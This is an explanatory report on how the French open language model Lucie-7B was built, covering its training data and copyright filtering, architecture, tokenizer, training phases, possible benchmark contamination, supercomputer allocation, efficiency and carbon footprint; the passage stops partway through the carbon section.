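# How the French open-source language model Lucie-7B was trained

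## What is Lucie-7B, and what text was it trained on?

Lucie-7B is an open language model for French, English, German, Spanish and Italian, with some ability to write computer code. The French software company LINAGORA and the OpenLLM-France community trained it from scratch in 2024 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. They published the model and nearly all of its training text. The name comes from the Latin *lux*, meaning light.

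A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Hunter (2025), in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, gives the example of "chocolaterie", which splits into "ch", "ocol", "ater" and "ie". The computation uses the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Lucie-7B has 6.7 billion of them, rounded up to seven in its name.

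Most of the training is pretraining. The program works through a very large body of text, predicts each token from the ones before it, and adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model's output therefore depends on the text it was trained on. Hunter gives the example of a corpus that repeats one sentence, "J'aime manger des céréales au dîner" (I like eating cereal at dinner). A model trained on it will always associate cereal with dinner. This is why pretraining needs varied text and trillions of tokens.

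A model that has had only this training is a base model, which continues text but has not learned to answer requests. In OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B*, the sample prompt contains a question about the capital of Spain, its answer, and a question about the capital of France. Lucie-7B produces "Paris", then continues the list with Italy, Great Britain, Switzerland, Portugal and Algeria, because such lists usually go on. Turning a base model into an assistant takes instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and answers.

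### The makers and what they wanted

LINAGORA has made open-source software since 2000, mainly office tools and speech transcription. It had 160 employees, according to *Lucie 7B* (Lorré, 2025). In July 2023 the company started OpenLLM-France, a community of firms, academic laboratories and individuals interested in generative models that outsiders could inspect. The community's Discord server had more than 1,100 members by March 2025. Lucie's model card lists eleven creators, five of them at LINAGORA and the others at the LORIA computing laboratory, the research agency CEA and a technological research institute.

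The group's first models were called Claire. Hunter, Louradour and colleagues (2023), in *The Claire French Dialogue Dataset*, gathered about 160 million words of French conversation transcripts and stage plays. That is far too little to train a model from scratch, so the team continued the pretraining of two existing base models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new material. This is cheap, but Hunter (2025), in *OpenLLM France*, points out that anyone who adapts a finished model inherits its biases and the secrecy about its data. It also limits research to the last steps of training.

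Lucie was the attempt to do all of the steps. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), the makers' technical report, describes three aims: to give French as much weight as English, to respect the rights attached to the training data, and to publish as much as possible. The first aim was a reaction to models such as Meta's Llama 3, which, by Lorré's figures, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, only 5% of them not English. Lorré's complaint is about both the language and the history, politics, religion and cooking that come with it. On publication, LINAGORA's general manager, Maudet (2024), had set out a strict code of conduct for the community that called for open code, a licence with no limits on who may use the model or for what, and public access to all the training data.

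Gouvert and colleagues were not trying to build a rival to ChatGPT. Hunter later advised anyone with a similar project to warn the public in advance that they are not making a French ChatGPT.

OpenLLM-France is also the name of a research project that is easy to confuse with the effort that produced Lucie-7B. The project, which calls itself OpenLLM France, grew out of the community and has nine official partners. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, funds it. According to Lorré, the project has 10.5 million euros, began on 1 September 2024, runs for two years and concentrates on education. It presents Lucie-7B as its first foundation model, but its kick-off took place only on 21 January 2025. The computing time for Lucie came from a separate grant by GENCI, the public body that allocates time on France's national supercomputers.

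### What the dataset contains

The Lucie Training Dataset is the collection of text that the makers assembled for pretraining. Hunter (2024), in *Towards more open LLM pretraining*, gave its size as 2,320.6 billion tokens, or about 2.3 trillion. (Two captions in the technical report have "billion" where the tables beside them show trillions.)

The French part of the dataset is much larger than originally planned. When LINAGORA (2024) presented Lucie at a conference that February, the plan was an even mixture of French and English, with about 140 billion tokens of French. The finished dataset has about 929 billion French tokens. Nearly all of the growth came from web pages, without which the French part would have about 188 billion tokens.

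About 74% of the dataset is web text from two existing collections. The French, German, Spanish and Italian pages came from RedPajama, which the company Together AI compiled from the archives of the non-profit web crawler Common Crawl. The French pages make up about 741 billion tokens. The English pages, about 468 billion tokens, came from FineWebEdu. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, made FineWebEdu by scoring web pages for educational value with an automatic classifier and keeping the best. No French collection of the same standard existed at the time, and in 2025 Hunter still judged that the best French web data available was not as good as the English.

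The most distinctive material is from Gallica, the digital library of the French National Library. Its scanned newspapers contribute roughly 122 billion tokens and its scanned books another 25 billion. Together they make up more than three quarters of the French text from outside the web. The documents are in the public domain, so they are old. Their text was extracted with optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of pages into text, often with errors. LINAGORA's 2024 slides show a page of stock-exchange prices whose columns were turned into stray letters, digits and punctuation.

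French doctoral theses add about 14 billion tokens, and papers from the open archive HAL about 16 billion. Parliamentary debates, written questions to ministers, amendments and legal texts add only around 2 billion tokens in French, but they are clean and their legal status is clear. The team took about 229 billion tokens of code from The Stack, a collection of source code under permissive licences. The training data also includes the Claire transcripts and some parallel text (passages paired with their translations, nearly all between French and English).

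### How French and English came out even

Upsampling means training on some texts more often than others, which changes the mixture without adding new text. If a source has *n* tokens and is used *w* times, its share of training is *n* × *w* divided by the sum of *n* × *w* over all sources. Lucie-7B's makers set *w* between one and three, depending on the source, which raised the total from 2,320.6 to 3,121.7 billion tokens.

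The effect by language follows from the technical report's tables and the shares on the model card:

| | In the dataset (billion tokens) | Share | Seen in training (billion tokens) | Share | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 929 | 40% | 1,010 | 32.4% | 1.1 |
| English | 612 | 26% | 1,036 | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| Code | 229 | 10% | 459 | 14.7% | 2.0 |
| German | 207 | 9% | 215 | 6.9% | 1.0 |
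| Spanish | 201 | 9% | 206 | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| Italian | 112 | 5% | 119 | 3.8% | 1.1 |
| Parallel text | 26 | 1% | 78 | 2.5% | 3.0 |

The balance between French and English therefore comes from repeating English text more than French. The model saw 424 billion more English tokens than the dataset holds, but only 81 billion more French ones, so the French share fell by almost eight points. The project was founded to correct the dominance of English, but it seems to have made this change for the sake of quality. Lorré describes the step as upsampling English and the better datasets, and in the process the web's share fell from 74% to 63%.

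The technical report is inconsistent about how many passes the training made over FineWebEdu. The text gives one pass, while the table of sources gives 1.5. The table must be right. With a single pass, FineWebEdu would supply 468 billion of the 1,036 billion English tokens, and the other English sources, which hold about 144 billion, would have to supply the remaining 568 billion. That would take an average of almost four passes, but no source had more than three. With 1.5 passes over FineWebEdu, the other sources need an average of only 2.3.

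These proportions describe the main phase of pretraining, which accounts for nearly all the tokens; a short last phase used a different mixture.

The limited supply of French text also left little room to train on more of it. For the successor models, Hunter counted about 500 billion tokens of French web text that met the team's standards and about 225 billion from other sources, almost all of it from OCR. A longer training run would mean repeating that text many times or letting the French share drop.

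### Filtering

For the scanned material the main tool was perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually stands in position *i* of a text of *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ )

A perplexity of 100 means that the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity, while a mangled table of share prices has a very high one, so a ceiling on perplexity removes the worst OCR without anyone having to read it. Gouvert and colleagues combined such thresholds with quality scores for the scans. Old spelling, verse and lists of names are also hard to predict, so a ceiling low enough to catch every bad scan would remove some good pages too.

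Deduplication deals with the opposite problem, text that appears too often. The same press release or legal notice can appear on thousands of web pages, and a model that is trained on it thousands of times will learn to reproduce it word for word, as in the cereal example. The team removed duplicates before setting the number of repetitions, so that any repetition would be deliberate.

Filters of this kind do not make the text harmless, because nineteenth-century newspapers express the prejudices of their time in fluent French. Hunter mentions banned-word lists and classifiers as remedies for toxic text, but also the argument that they should not be used too freely, because a model may need training on such language to recognise it when a user types it. According to the model card, Lucie-7B may have been trained on offensive text and may produce some.

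Two further filters concern rights. For books, the team checked when the authors had died, because copyright in France generally lasts for seventy years after the author's death, and a book that is free to copy in the United States may still be protected in Europe. For web pages, the team used robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers that are barred from all or part of the site. It dropped every site that had no such file or whose file barred Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024.

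### Did the makers respect the rights to the text?

GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) makes the strongest version of the claim, that the dataset contains only documents that are open-access or under an open licence, apart from one subcorpus that the makers described but did not redistribute. This is a fair description of the Gallica scans, the parliamentary records and the source code. It does not fit the web pages, at least if "open access" means permission to reuse, since most of what people put on the web is under copyright and carries no licence.

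The makers' legal basis for using those pages was an exception in the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. It lets anyone mine text to which they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online content the reservation must be machine-readable. GENCI also refers to this opt-out. The robots.txt filter is a way of honouring it, and is careful in two respects. It drops sites that have no robots.txt file, even though a missing file forbids nothing. The July 2024 test also took account of owners who opted out after Common Crawl had copied their pages.

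Filtering by robots.txt still leaves gaps. Whoever runs a site sets its robots.txt file but may not own what is posted there, so a pirated article on a permissive site gets through. An owner may also have allowed Common Crawl in for the sake of its archive, without considering language models. Hunter calls this filtering "imperfect" and asks whether later refusals should apply retroactively. The alternative is to accept only text with a known open licence or from trusted domains, but Hunter objects that this would cause a severe loss of tokens. Three quarters of Lucie's raw data came from the web, so a licence-only rule would have produced a different and much smaller training set. I would claim less than GENCI does, only that the makers followed the opt-out rule for the web and had firmer grounds for most of the rest.

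The Persée collection is the clearest failure. The team took 5.75 billion tokens from Persée, a French portal of digitised scholarly journals, and found after training had begun that the collection included copyrighted material. They kept it in the training data but left it out of the published dataset. It makes up only about a quarter of one per cent of the raw tokens, but withholding it breaks Maudet's rule that all of the training data must be public, and nobody outside the project can now rebuild the training set exactly. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on their openness, accordingly notes that the documentation covers almost all the datasets but that some data is not shared.

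In another version of the model card, apparently an earlier one, OpenLLM-France asked people to use Lucie-7B only for non-commercial purposes while talks with the copyright holder of one subcorpus continued. The card does not name the subcorpus, but Persée is the most likely candidate.

Some of the sources that the makers published also have restrictive or unclear licensing. A few, including the Claire dialogues, have licences that forbid commercial use, and for others the makers could give no specific licence. The dataset also includes French subtitles from YouTube videos, where the right to reuse the words depends on what each uploader agreed to and whether the uploader owned them. All of these sources are small compared with the web pages, but the non-commercial ones restrict the dataset as a whole, while the model's licence allows commercial use. Hunter reports that the team avoids such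 sources in its newer models for that reason.

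## How was the model designed and trained?

The team took a proven network design from Meta's Llama 3.1 and reduced two of its dimensions. Its own decisions mostly concerned the tokenizer, the training schedule and the text used in the last phase of training.

### The network

Llama 3.1 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It uses an embedding table to convert each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers (the hidden size). The vector then passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it. The model uses a second table to turn the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

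The first half of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier in the text. In "la chocolaterie est fermée" (the chocolate shop is closed), the ending of "fermée" depends on the noun two words earlier. For each token, the layer computes three vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of those tokens' values.

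Lucie-7B has 32 attention heads in each layer, which work in parallel with vectors of 128 numbers. Every head has its own queries, but groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, so there are only 8 sets. Sharing saves memory when the model generates text, because the program has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For a text of 32,000 tokens at 16-bit precision, they take up about 4.2 gigabytes, compared with 16.8 without sharing.

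The second half of the layer, the feed-forward part, works on each token separately. Two matrices each expand the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288. The layer passes one result through the function *x*/(1 + e^(−*x*)), multiplies it by the other, and uses a third matrix to bring the product back to 4,096 numbers. Before each half, a normalisation step divides the vector by its root mean square to keep the numbers in a workable range, then multiplies each entry by a trained factor.

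The comparison of queries with keys would take no account of distance without some code for position. Lucie-7B uses rotary position encoding. It treats the 128 numbers of a query or key as 64 pairs and rotates each pair like the hand of a clock. At position *m*, pair *i* (counting from 0 to 63) turns by

angle = *m* × *b*^(−*i*/64)

where *b* is the rotary base, at first 500,000. When the layer compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the match depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The first pairs turn quickly and register short distances, while the last ones need more than two million tokens for a full turn.

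These dimensions determine the number of parameters:

| Component | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two embedding tables | 2 × 65,024 × 4,096 | 532,676,608 |
| Attention | 32 × (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) | 1,342,177,280 |
| Feed-forward | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 4,831,838,208 |
| Normalisation in the layers | 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Final normalisation | 4,096 | 4,096 |
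| Total | | 6,706,958,336 |

Each embedding table therefore has 266.3 million parameters. Each layer has 41.9 million for attention, 151.0 million for the feed-forward part and 8,192 for normalisation. The 1,024 in the attention row is the combined width of the 8 shared sets of keys or values. The total exactly matches the figure OpenLLM-France gives on the model card. As Lorré points out, most of the weights are in the feed-forward part, which has 72% of them.

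According to the model card, Lucie-7B has the same architecture as Llama 3.1. The design is the same, but Lucie-7B has a smaller feed-forward size and vocabulary than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has a feed-forward size of 14,336 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. These two differences account for all of Llama's 1.3 billion additional parameters.

### The tokenizer

The team trained its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the smallest units of text, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It then repeats the search with the new token included, building longer tokens from shorter ones. The team stopped when the vocabulary reached 65,024 tokens. Common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones stay in several pieces.

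Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. In Hunter's example, "J'adore la chocolaterie" (I love the chocolate shop) has four words and eight tokens, a fertility of two. Splitting it into characters would give 21 tokens. When fertility is low, a model takes less compute to run because it makes fewer predictions for the same text, and more text fits into its context. Fertility also depends on the language. A tokenizer trained mainly on English has mostly English words in its vocabulary and splits French words into more pieces, which is a good reason not to reuse one for a model intended for French.

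Lucie's vocabulary is about half the size of Llama 3.1's. A larger vocabulary can reduce the number of tokens per word, especially when it has to cover five languages and code, but each additional token adds 8,192 parameters, in the form of one row in each of the two embedding tables. The team later chose a larger vocabulary for one of Lucie's successors, with 128,000 tokens according to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*. Token counts for different models are only roughly comparable, because a trillion tokens contain less text if the tokenizer cuts words into smaller pieces.

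Lucie's tokenizer always splits numbers into single digits, so 1789 takes four tokens. Gouvert and colleagues do not explain the choice, but it is usually meant to help with arithmetic. Byte-pair encoding would otherwise merge digits that often occur together, so 1789 might be one token and 1788 two, and the model would have to learn the value of each combination separately. With single digits, the model can in principle apply the same rule to every number. Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps up to three digits together.

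Preparing the text this way took little computation compared with training the model. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) estimates that the whole dataset took 383 hours on 40 processor cores, extrapolating from 20 hours for 120 billion tokens. Training the tokenizer took only a few processor-hours.

### The main phase

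Pretraining had three phases, with the following settings according to the model card:

| | Main phase | Context extension | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3.1 trillion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Steps | 753,851 | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| Context length (tokens) | 4,096 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Sequences per step | 256, rising to 1,024 | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | rising to 0.0003, then falling to 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.00003, falling to 0 |
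| Rotary base | 500,000 | 20 million | 20 million |

In each step, the program computes the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, for a batch of sequences. It then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

The batch size grew in steps of 64 sequences over the first 10 million sequences, up to a full size of 4.2 million tokens. Small batches are efficient early in training, when almost any text moves the parameters in a useful direction and frequent updates matter more than precise ones. Later, larger batches average out the peculiarities of individual texts.

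The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 2 million sequences, then followed half a cosine wave down to a tenth of that peak. The peak is the same as in Llama 3, and the exact value may not have mattered much. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares two models trained for 2 trillion tokens each, one with a peak of 0.0003 and the other with 0.0006. The team then lowered the rate to zero over another 100 billion tokens, and the models averaged 73.8 and 73.9 on nine multiple-choice tests.

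The team used AdamW as the optimiser, the rule that turns these directions into changes to the parameters. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to adjust the changes. The team also capped the overall size of the gradient so that a single unusual batch could not disrupt training. An earlier OLMo model, for example, had sudden jumps in the loss, some of which its makers linked to documents with long repeated sequences.

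Lucie's training run was stable, according to Gouvert and colleagues, and the loss was still falling when it ended. This suggests that the model could have learned more from additional text, although part of the late decline must come from the falling learning rate, which lowers the loss by itself because the parameters fluctuate less. The loss curve therefore cannot show how much another trillion tokens would have improved the model.

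### Longer texts

The team first trained the model with a context length of 4,096 tokens, or a few pages of text. Training with long contexts from the start would have taken a lot of compute, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. The team therefore extended the context length afterwards by training on 5 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000.

Raising the rotary base to 20 million slows the rotation of every pair of dimensions except the first. During the main phase, half of the 64 pairs never completed a full turn within the 4,096 tokens. With the old base, these slow pairs would have reached angles at 32,000 tokens that had never occurred in training. With the new base, 28 of these 32 slow pairs stay within their old range at that length. The change also alters the angles at short distances, so the model needs some training to adapt.

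Training on 32,000-token sequences also requires long documents. Most web pages are much shorter than that, and a sequence made up of many unrelated pages has few long-range connections for the model to learn from. Gouvert and colleagues therefore upsampled long documents tenfold. They did this within each source, because otherwise books and theses would have displaced most of the web text.

To check the result, the team used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short piece of information at different depths in texts of different lengths and asks the model for it. They ran the test after each of the three phases, and OpenLLM-France published a chart of each set of results with the model. The test is fairly easy because the model only has to find a sentence and repeat it. A good result means that the model can retrieve information from distant parts of a text, but summarising a long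 report or combining facts from several chapters is harder.

### Annealing

The last phase, annealing, used another 5 billion tokens and took about 13 hours. Annealing saves the best text for the end, when the learning rate is falling to zero and no later training will overwrite what the model has learned. Many developers now call this mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, defines mid-training as an annealing stage on a smaller, better mixture to improve skills such as mathematics.

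Lucie's annealing phase was very short compared with those of OLMo 2 and its successor. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used 50 billion tokens, and its successor, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), used 100 billion.

The annealing mix combined new material with text from the main phase, and Lorré describes its focus as mathematical. It included Flan v2, a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. Gouvert and colleagues chose the mix by its effect on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in English that take several steps to solve. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and Lucie-7B's scores were:

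| After | GSM8K score | Correct answers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 8.4% | 111 |
| Context extension | 6.7% | 88 |
| Annealing | 23.5% | 310 |

The small fall after the context extension could be due to chance, but the rise after annealing is far too large for that. The rise came from less than 0.2% of the training tokens.

About 80% of the annealing mix was English, although the model's makers wanted French and English to have equal weight. The 4 billion English tokens hardly change the overall language shares, since the main phase had a trillion tokens, but each token has the most influence during annealing. The choice of test is probably part of the reason for the English majority. GSM8K is in English, as is most of Flan v2, and a team that selects a mixture by its score on an English arithmetic test has no reason to include French.

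### Did the model practise on the test?

A collection of tasks with answers can easily include the benchmarks on which developers later test their models. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Google team behind Flan v2 merged earlier collections into 1,836 tasks and added chain-of-thought data, meaning answers that spell out the reasoning step by step. The raw collection very probably contains GSM8K's training questions, since they come with such answers and the paper cites GSM8K. It probably also contains training questions from ARC, a set of school science questions on which the Lucie team evaluated its model. Longpre and colleagues left out MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks.

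Whether these questions reached Lucie-7B depends on the filtering. Gouvert and colleagues followed the preprocessing of OLMo 2. Its makers collected the training, validation and test questions from all their benchmarks and removed every Flan document that shared at least 10% of its word sequences with any of them. GSM8K was among those benchmarks, so this filter would have removed its questions. However, Lucie's makers link to the unfiltered copy of Flan, so the filter would have had to be applied afterwards. Open-Orca's *The WHOLE FLAN Collection!* describes that copy as the full dataset, at about 300 gigabytes, and the file list of Open-Orca's *FLAN* (2023) includes the chain-of-thought part.

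If the GSM8K training questions stayed in the training data, Lucie-7B would have been trained on problems of the same kind as the test questions, with worked solutions in the same style. Its score would then be a weaker measure of general arithmetic ability. This would not be cheating in the ordinary sense, because the test questions are different, and OLMo 2's developers openly added the training questions to their own mixture.

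The OLMo 2 experiments suggest that Flan can raise the score without any such questions. Starting from one checkpoint, the team tried several mixtures of 50 billion tokens and tested each on 200 GSM8K problems. The checkpoint originally scored 28.5%. Lowering the learning rate while training on ordinary pretraining text gave 27.0%, so annealing alone did not help with arithmetic. A mixture with better web text and a few GSM8K training questions stayed at 28.5%. A mixture with filtered Flan and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, but no dedicated mathematics data, reached 46.0%. Much of that gain probably comes from learning to work through the steps and end with a number. A base model may already be able to do some of the arithmetic but fail because it continues the text in some other way.

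Lucie's jump from 6.7% to 23.5% could have the same cause, or it could come from the mathematical text in the mix. Only a second annealing run without Flan could separate the two. Choosing the mix by GSM8K score also somewhat inflates the final score, because it favours whichever candidate happens to suit that test. The OLMo 2 team limited this bias by using only 200 GSM8K problems for development and reporting final results on the other 1,119.

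Gouvert and colleagues were not satisfied with the gain and concluded that they had introduced mathematics and code too late. This is convincing for mathematics, since a few billion tokens at the end of training are unlikely to teach a new skill, though they can improve an existing one. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.1% before its mid-training began, slightly more than Lucie-7B scored at the end of its training. Their conclusion is harder to understand for code, which made up almost 15% of the main training phase.

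OpenLLM-France trained the successor models differently. For Luciole-8B, it used about 5 trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code from the second phase on. The model card gives that phase as 1 trillion tokens in one place and 1.5 trillion in another; the number of sequences supports the larger figure. Annealing then used half a trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as for Lucie-7B, and included instruction-style and reasoning data. The extension to longer contexts came last. Code still makes up only 9.2% of the whole, a smaller share than in Lucie's training, so the team seems to have reconsidered when to use code more than how much to use.

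## How much computing did the training take, and who provided it?

Training Lucie-7B took between 500,000 and 575,000 GPU-hours, depending on the published total. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. LINAGORA did not have to pay for this time because open research projects, including those of companies, can use Jean Zay for free.

### The supercomputer and its operators

GENCI, which granted the time, is a company the French public authorities created in 2007 to equip the country's three national computing centres. The state owns 49% of it, and public research bodies and the universities own the rest. One of the centres, IDRIS, belongs to the national research organisation CNRS. IDRIS houses and runs Jean Zay and helps researchers use it.

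In a 2018 report on artificial intelligence, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani recommended a supercomputer for the field. According to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, the company was already looking for a new machine for IDRIS and added the needs of AI researchers to its tender. The resulting machine, Jean Zay, opened in 2019 for both AI and scientific simulation.

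Lucie-7B was trained on the machine's fourth extension, a partition (a section with its own type of hardware) for which GENCI received 40 million euros. GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024) lists 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors in the partition, in 364 nodes of four. Running every processor nonstop for a year would supply 12.75 million GPU-hours. The realistic yearly figure is about 11.4 million, and training Lucie-7B used about 5% of that.

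IDRIS did not have enough electricity and cooling to run the new processors alongside all its existing ones, so it dismantled more than half of the partition that used ordinary processors. GENCI's *Annual Report 2024* acknowledges "legitimate concerns among users" and describes how other researchers' projects moved to Adastra, another national supercomputer.

### How LINAGORA got the time

Research teams normally apply to GENCI for computing time in one of two ways. The director of the computing centre can approve requests below 50,000 GPU-hours at any time of year, according to a GENCI presentation (2024). Larger requests go to expert committees, which meet twice a year. Lucie-7B needed at least ten times the 50,000-hour limit, but its computing time came through a special programme, the Grand Challenges.

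GENCI has run Grand Challenges on each of its new machines since 2008. In these rounds, a few very large projects can use up to the whole machine before normal service begins. Their work also tests the equipment under heavy load before GENCI formally accepts it from the manufacturer. GENCI's *Le cahier des avancées scientifiques des supercalcultateurs Joliot-Curie Adastra* (2024), which presents a round of Grand Challenges on two other machines, gives scientific and societal interest as the selection criteria.

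The Jean Zay round began in July 2024 with thirteen projects, nine from companies and four from academic groups. They had the new partition to themselves for three months. GENCI names many of the participants but doesn't say how many applications it received or why it chose these projects. LINAGORA's grant number is 2024-GC011015444, where "GC" presumably stands for Grand Challenge. The project's publications acknowledge the grant but don't give its size in hours.

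Most of Lucie's training took place between September and December. The partition opened to other users in early October, so the team did much of the work on a shared machine, using 512 processors, or 35% of the partition.

Lucie's allocation was large, but other projects also had large ones. GENCI's *VigogneLLM* (2025) describes a project that used 250,000 H100 hours to adapt five small existing models to French. In 2025 the company LightOn used 800,000 H100 hours to train its model Scribe. According to GENCI, demand for computing time on Jean Zay reached five times the supply that year.

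### How 512 processors train one model

A single H100 would have taken 57 years to do the 500,000 hours of work. It also has too little memory, at 80 gigabytes. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and the optimiser's two running averages. That comes to 107 gigabytes for 6.7 billion parameters. The team therefore divided the work in three ways at once.

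Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several processors. Lucie-7B's makers used groups of four, so each processor handled 8 of the 32 attention heads and a quarter of the feed-forward part. The four processors must combine their partial results in every layer, which takes a lot of communication. Since a Jean Zay node has four H100s, a group can fit inside one node, where the connections are fastest.

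Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. One group of four processors computes the first 8 layers and passes its results to the group with the next 8, and so on through four stages. To keep all the stages busy, the program cuts each batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another, as on an assembly line. Some processors still wait at the beginning and end of each batch. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches of equal duration,

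idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

Four stages of four processors make 16 processors for one complete copy of the model. Data parallelism then runs many copies on different text and averages their gradients after each step, so that the copies stay identical. The number of copies is 512 / (4 × 4) = 32. (Gouvert and colleagues print this formula upside down, which would give one thirty-second of a copy.)

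At the full batch size of 1,024 sequences, each copy of the model processes 32 sequences per step. If they go through the pipeline one at a time, the idle share is 3/35, or about 9%. If they go through in groups of four, they form only 8 micro-batches and the idle share rises to 3/11, or about 27%. The team did not publish the micro-batch size it used on the H100s.

### The speed trials

In spring 2024 the team compared three software libraries for distributed training. DeepSpeed was faster than FSDP, and Megatron-DeepSpeed was about as fast as DeepSpeed. The team chose Megatron-DeepSpeed because two earlier projects had used it on Jean Zay: BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research collaboration, and CroissantLLM, a small French-English model.

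The team then tested ways of dividing the model, using 8 to 128 A100s, the generation before the H100. It tried no division, two-way tensor parallelism, two-way pipeline parallelism, and both together. Training with undivided copies was clearly the slowest, even though the team spread the optimiser's data over the processors so that each copy would fit in memory. Combining both methods was the fastest.

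Gouvert and colleagues concluded from this that a balanced division works best, and they used four-way tensor and four-way pipeline parallelism on the H100s. They were extrapolating, because the published trials include neither that configuration nor any H100s. The two-way combination already fitted on A100s, which have the same 80 gigabytes of memory as the H100s. The finer division may have slowed training, because it adds communication and pipeline stages, and a faster processor loses more potential work while it waits.

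In the trials, the processors handled more tokens per second with batches of 512 sequences than with batches of 192, but the loss fell more slowly for the same amount of text. As a compromise, the team increased the batch size gradually. In practice this favoured speed, because the increase took up only the first 1.3% of the main phase, and the rest of that phase used batches twice as large as any in the trials.

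### Three published totals

| GPU-hours | Source | Coverage | Equivalent on 512 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | Gouvert and colleagues | Main phase | 41 days |
| About 550,000 | OpenLLM-France | Pretraining | 45 days |
| 574,564 | Léobet and colleagues | Training campaign, without earlier experiments and failed runs | 47 days |

The later phases of pretraining, context extension and annealing, took about 13 hours each on 128 processors, or 3,300 GPU-hours together, which is too little to explain the differences. The rest could be rounding, restarts, or time in which jobs occupied processors without training. The precision of the largest total suggests that it comes from the computing centre's own records. Pierre-François Lavallée, who co-wrote the assessment, directs IDRIS.

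All three totals are much smaller than the 1.1 million GPU-hours that 512 processors in constant use would have supplied over the campaign's roughly three months. The processors seem to have worked on Lucie-7B for only about half of that time. The main phase ran as a series of jobs of at most 20 hours each, so it took about fifty jobs or more, probably with waiting time between them.

### How efficiently did the processors work?

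GPU-hours measure how long the processors were in use, while the number of arithmetic operations measures the work they did. Lucie-7B's makers published no such number, but a common rule of thumb gives an independent estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out the gradients. For the main phase,

6 × 6.7 billion × 3.12 trillion ≈ 1.26 × 10²³ operations

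Spread over 500,000 GPU-hours, this is about 70 trillion operations per second per processor, or roughly 7% of the H100's nominal peak of about 989 trillion at this precision. With the total of 574,564 GPU-hours, the figure is 6%.

No training run reaches the nominal peak, but 7% is low. Meta has reported 1.46 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 138 trillion per second per GPU, which is 14% of the peak. At that rate, Lucie-7B's main phase would have taken about 250,000 GPU-hours.

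Possible reasons for the gap include the fine division of the model, slow communication between nodes, early problems with a new machine, and recomputation, in which a program saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again. The rule does not count this extra work. Meta also had far more engineers to tune its software.

The rule is accurate enough for this comparison. Including attention's comparisons between tokens would add about 8% at Lucie's main context length, and excluding the embedding table, which takes almost no arithmetic, would subtract about 4%. The GPU-hours are less certain, because neither LINAGORA nor Meta explains exactly which hours it counted. If Meta's total includes work after pretraining, its processors ran at more than 14% efficiency.

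The operation count also affects how the model is classified under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ operations as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model, and Lucie-7B is just above it. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about eighty times Lucie's count. Léobet and colleagues likewise classify Lucie-7B as general-purpose AI without systemic risk.

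### Carbon

In 2025 Gouvert and colleagues estimated the training's carbon footprint at 12.85 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that expresses greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. They multiplied 500,000 GPU-hours by GENCI's figure of 25.7 grams per GPU-hour. They mention electricity and cooling but not the manufacture of the equipment, so the estimate appears to cover only the machine's operation.

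The 2026 assessment arrives at 21.1 tonnes, from 574,564 GPU-hours at 36.7 grams each. Léobet and colleagues included manufacturing by dividing the emissions from making each part of the system by its expected lifetime. They added the yearly emissions from operation and divided the sum by 11.39 million GPU-hours:

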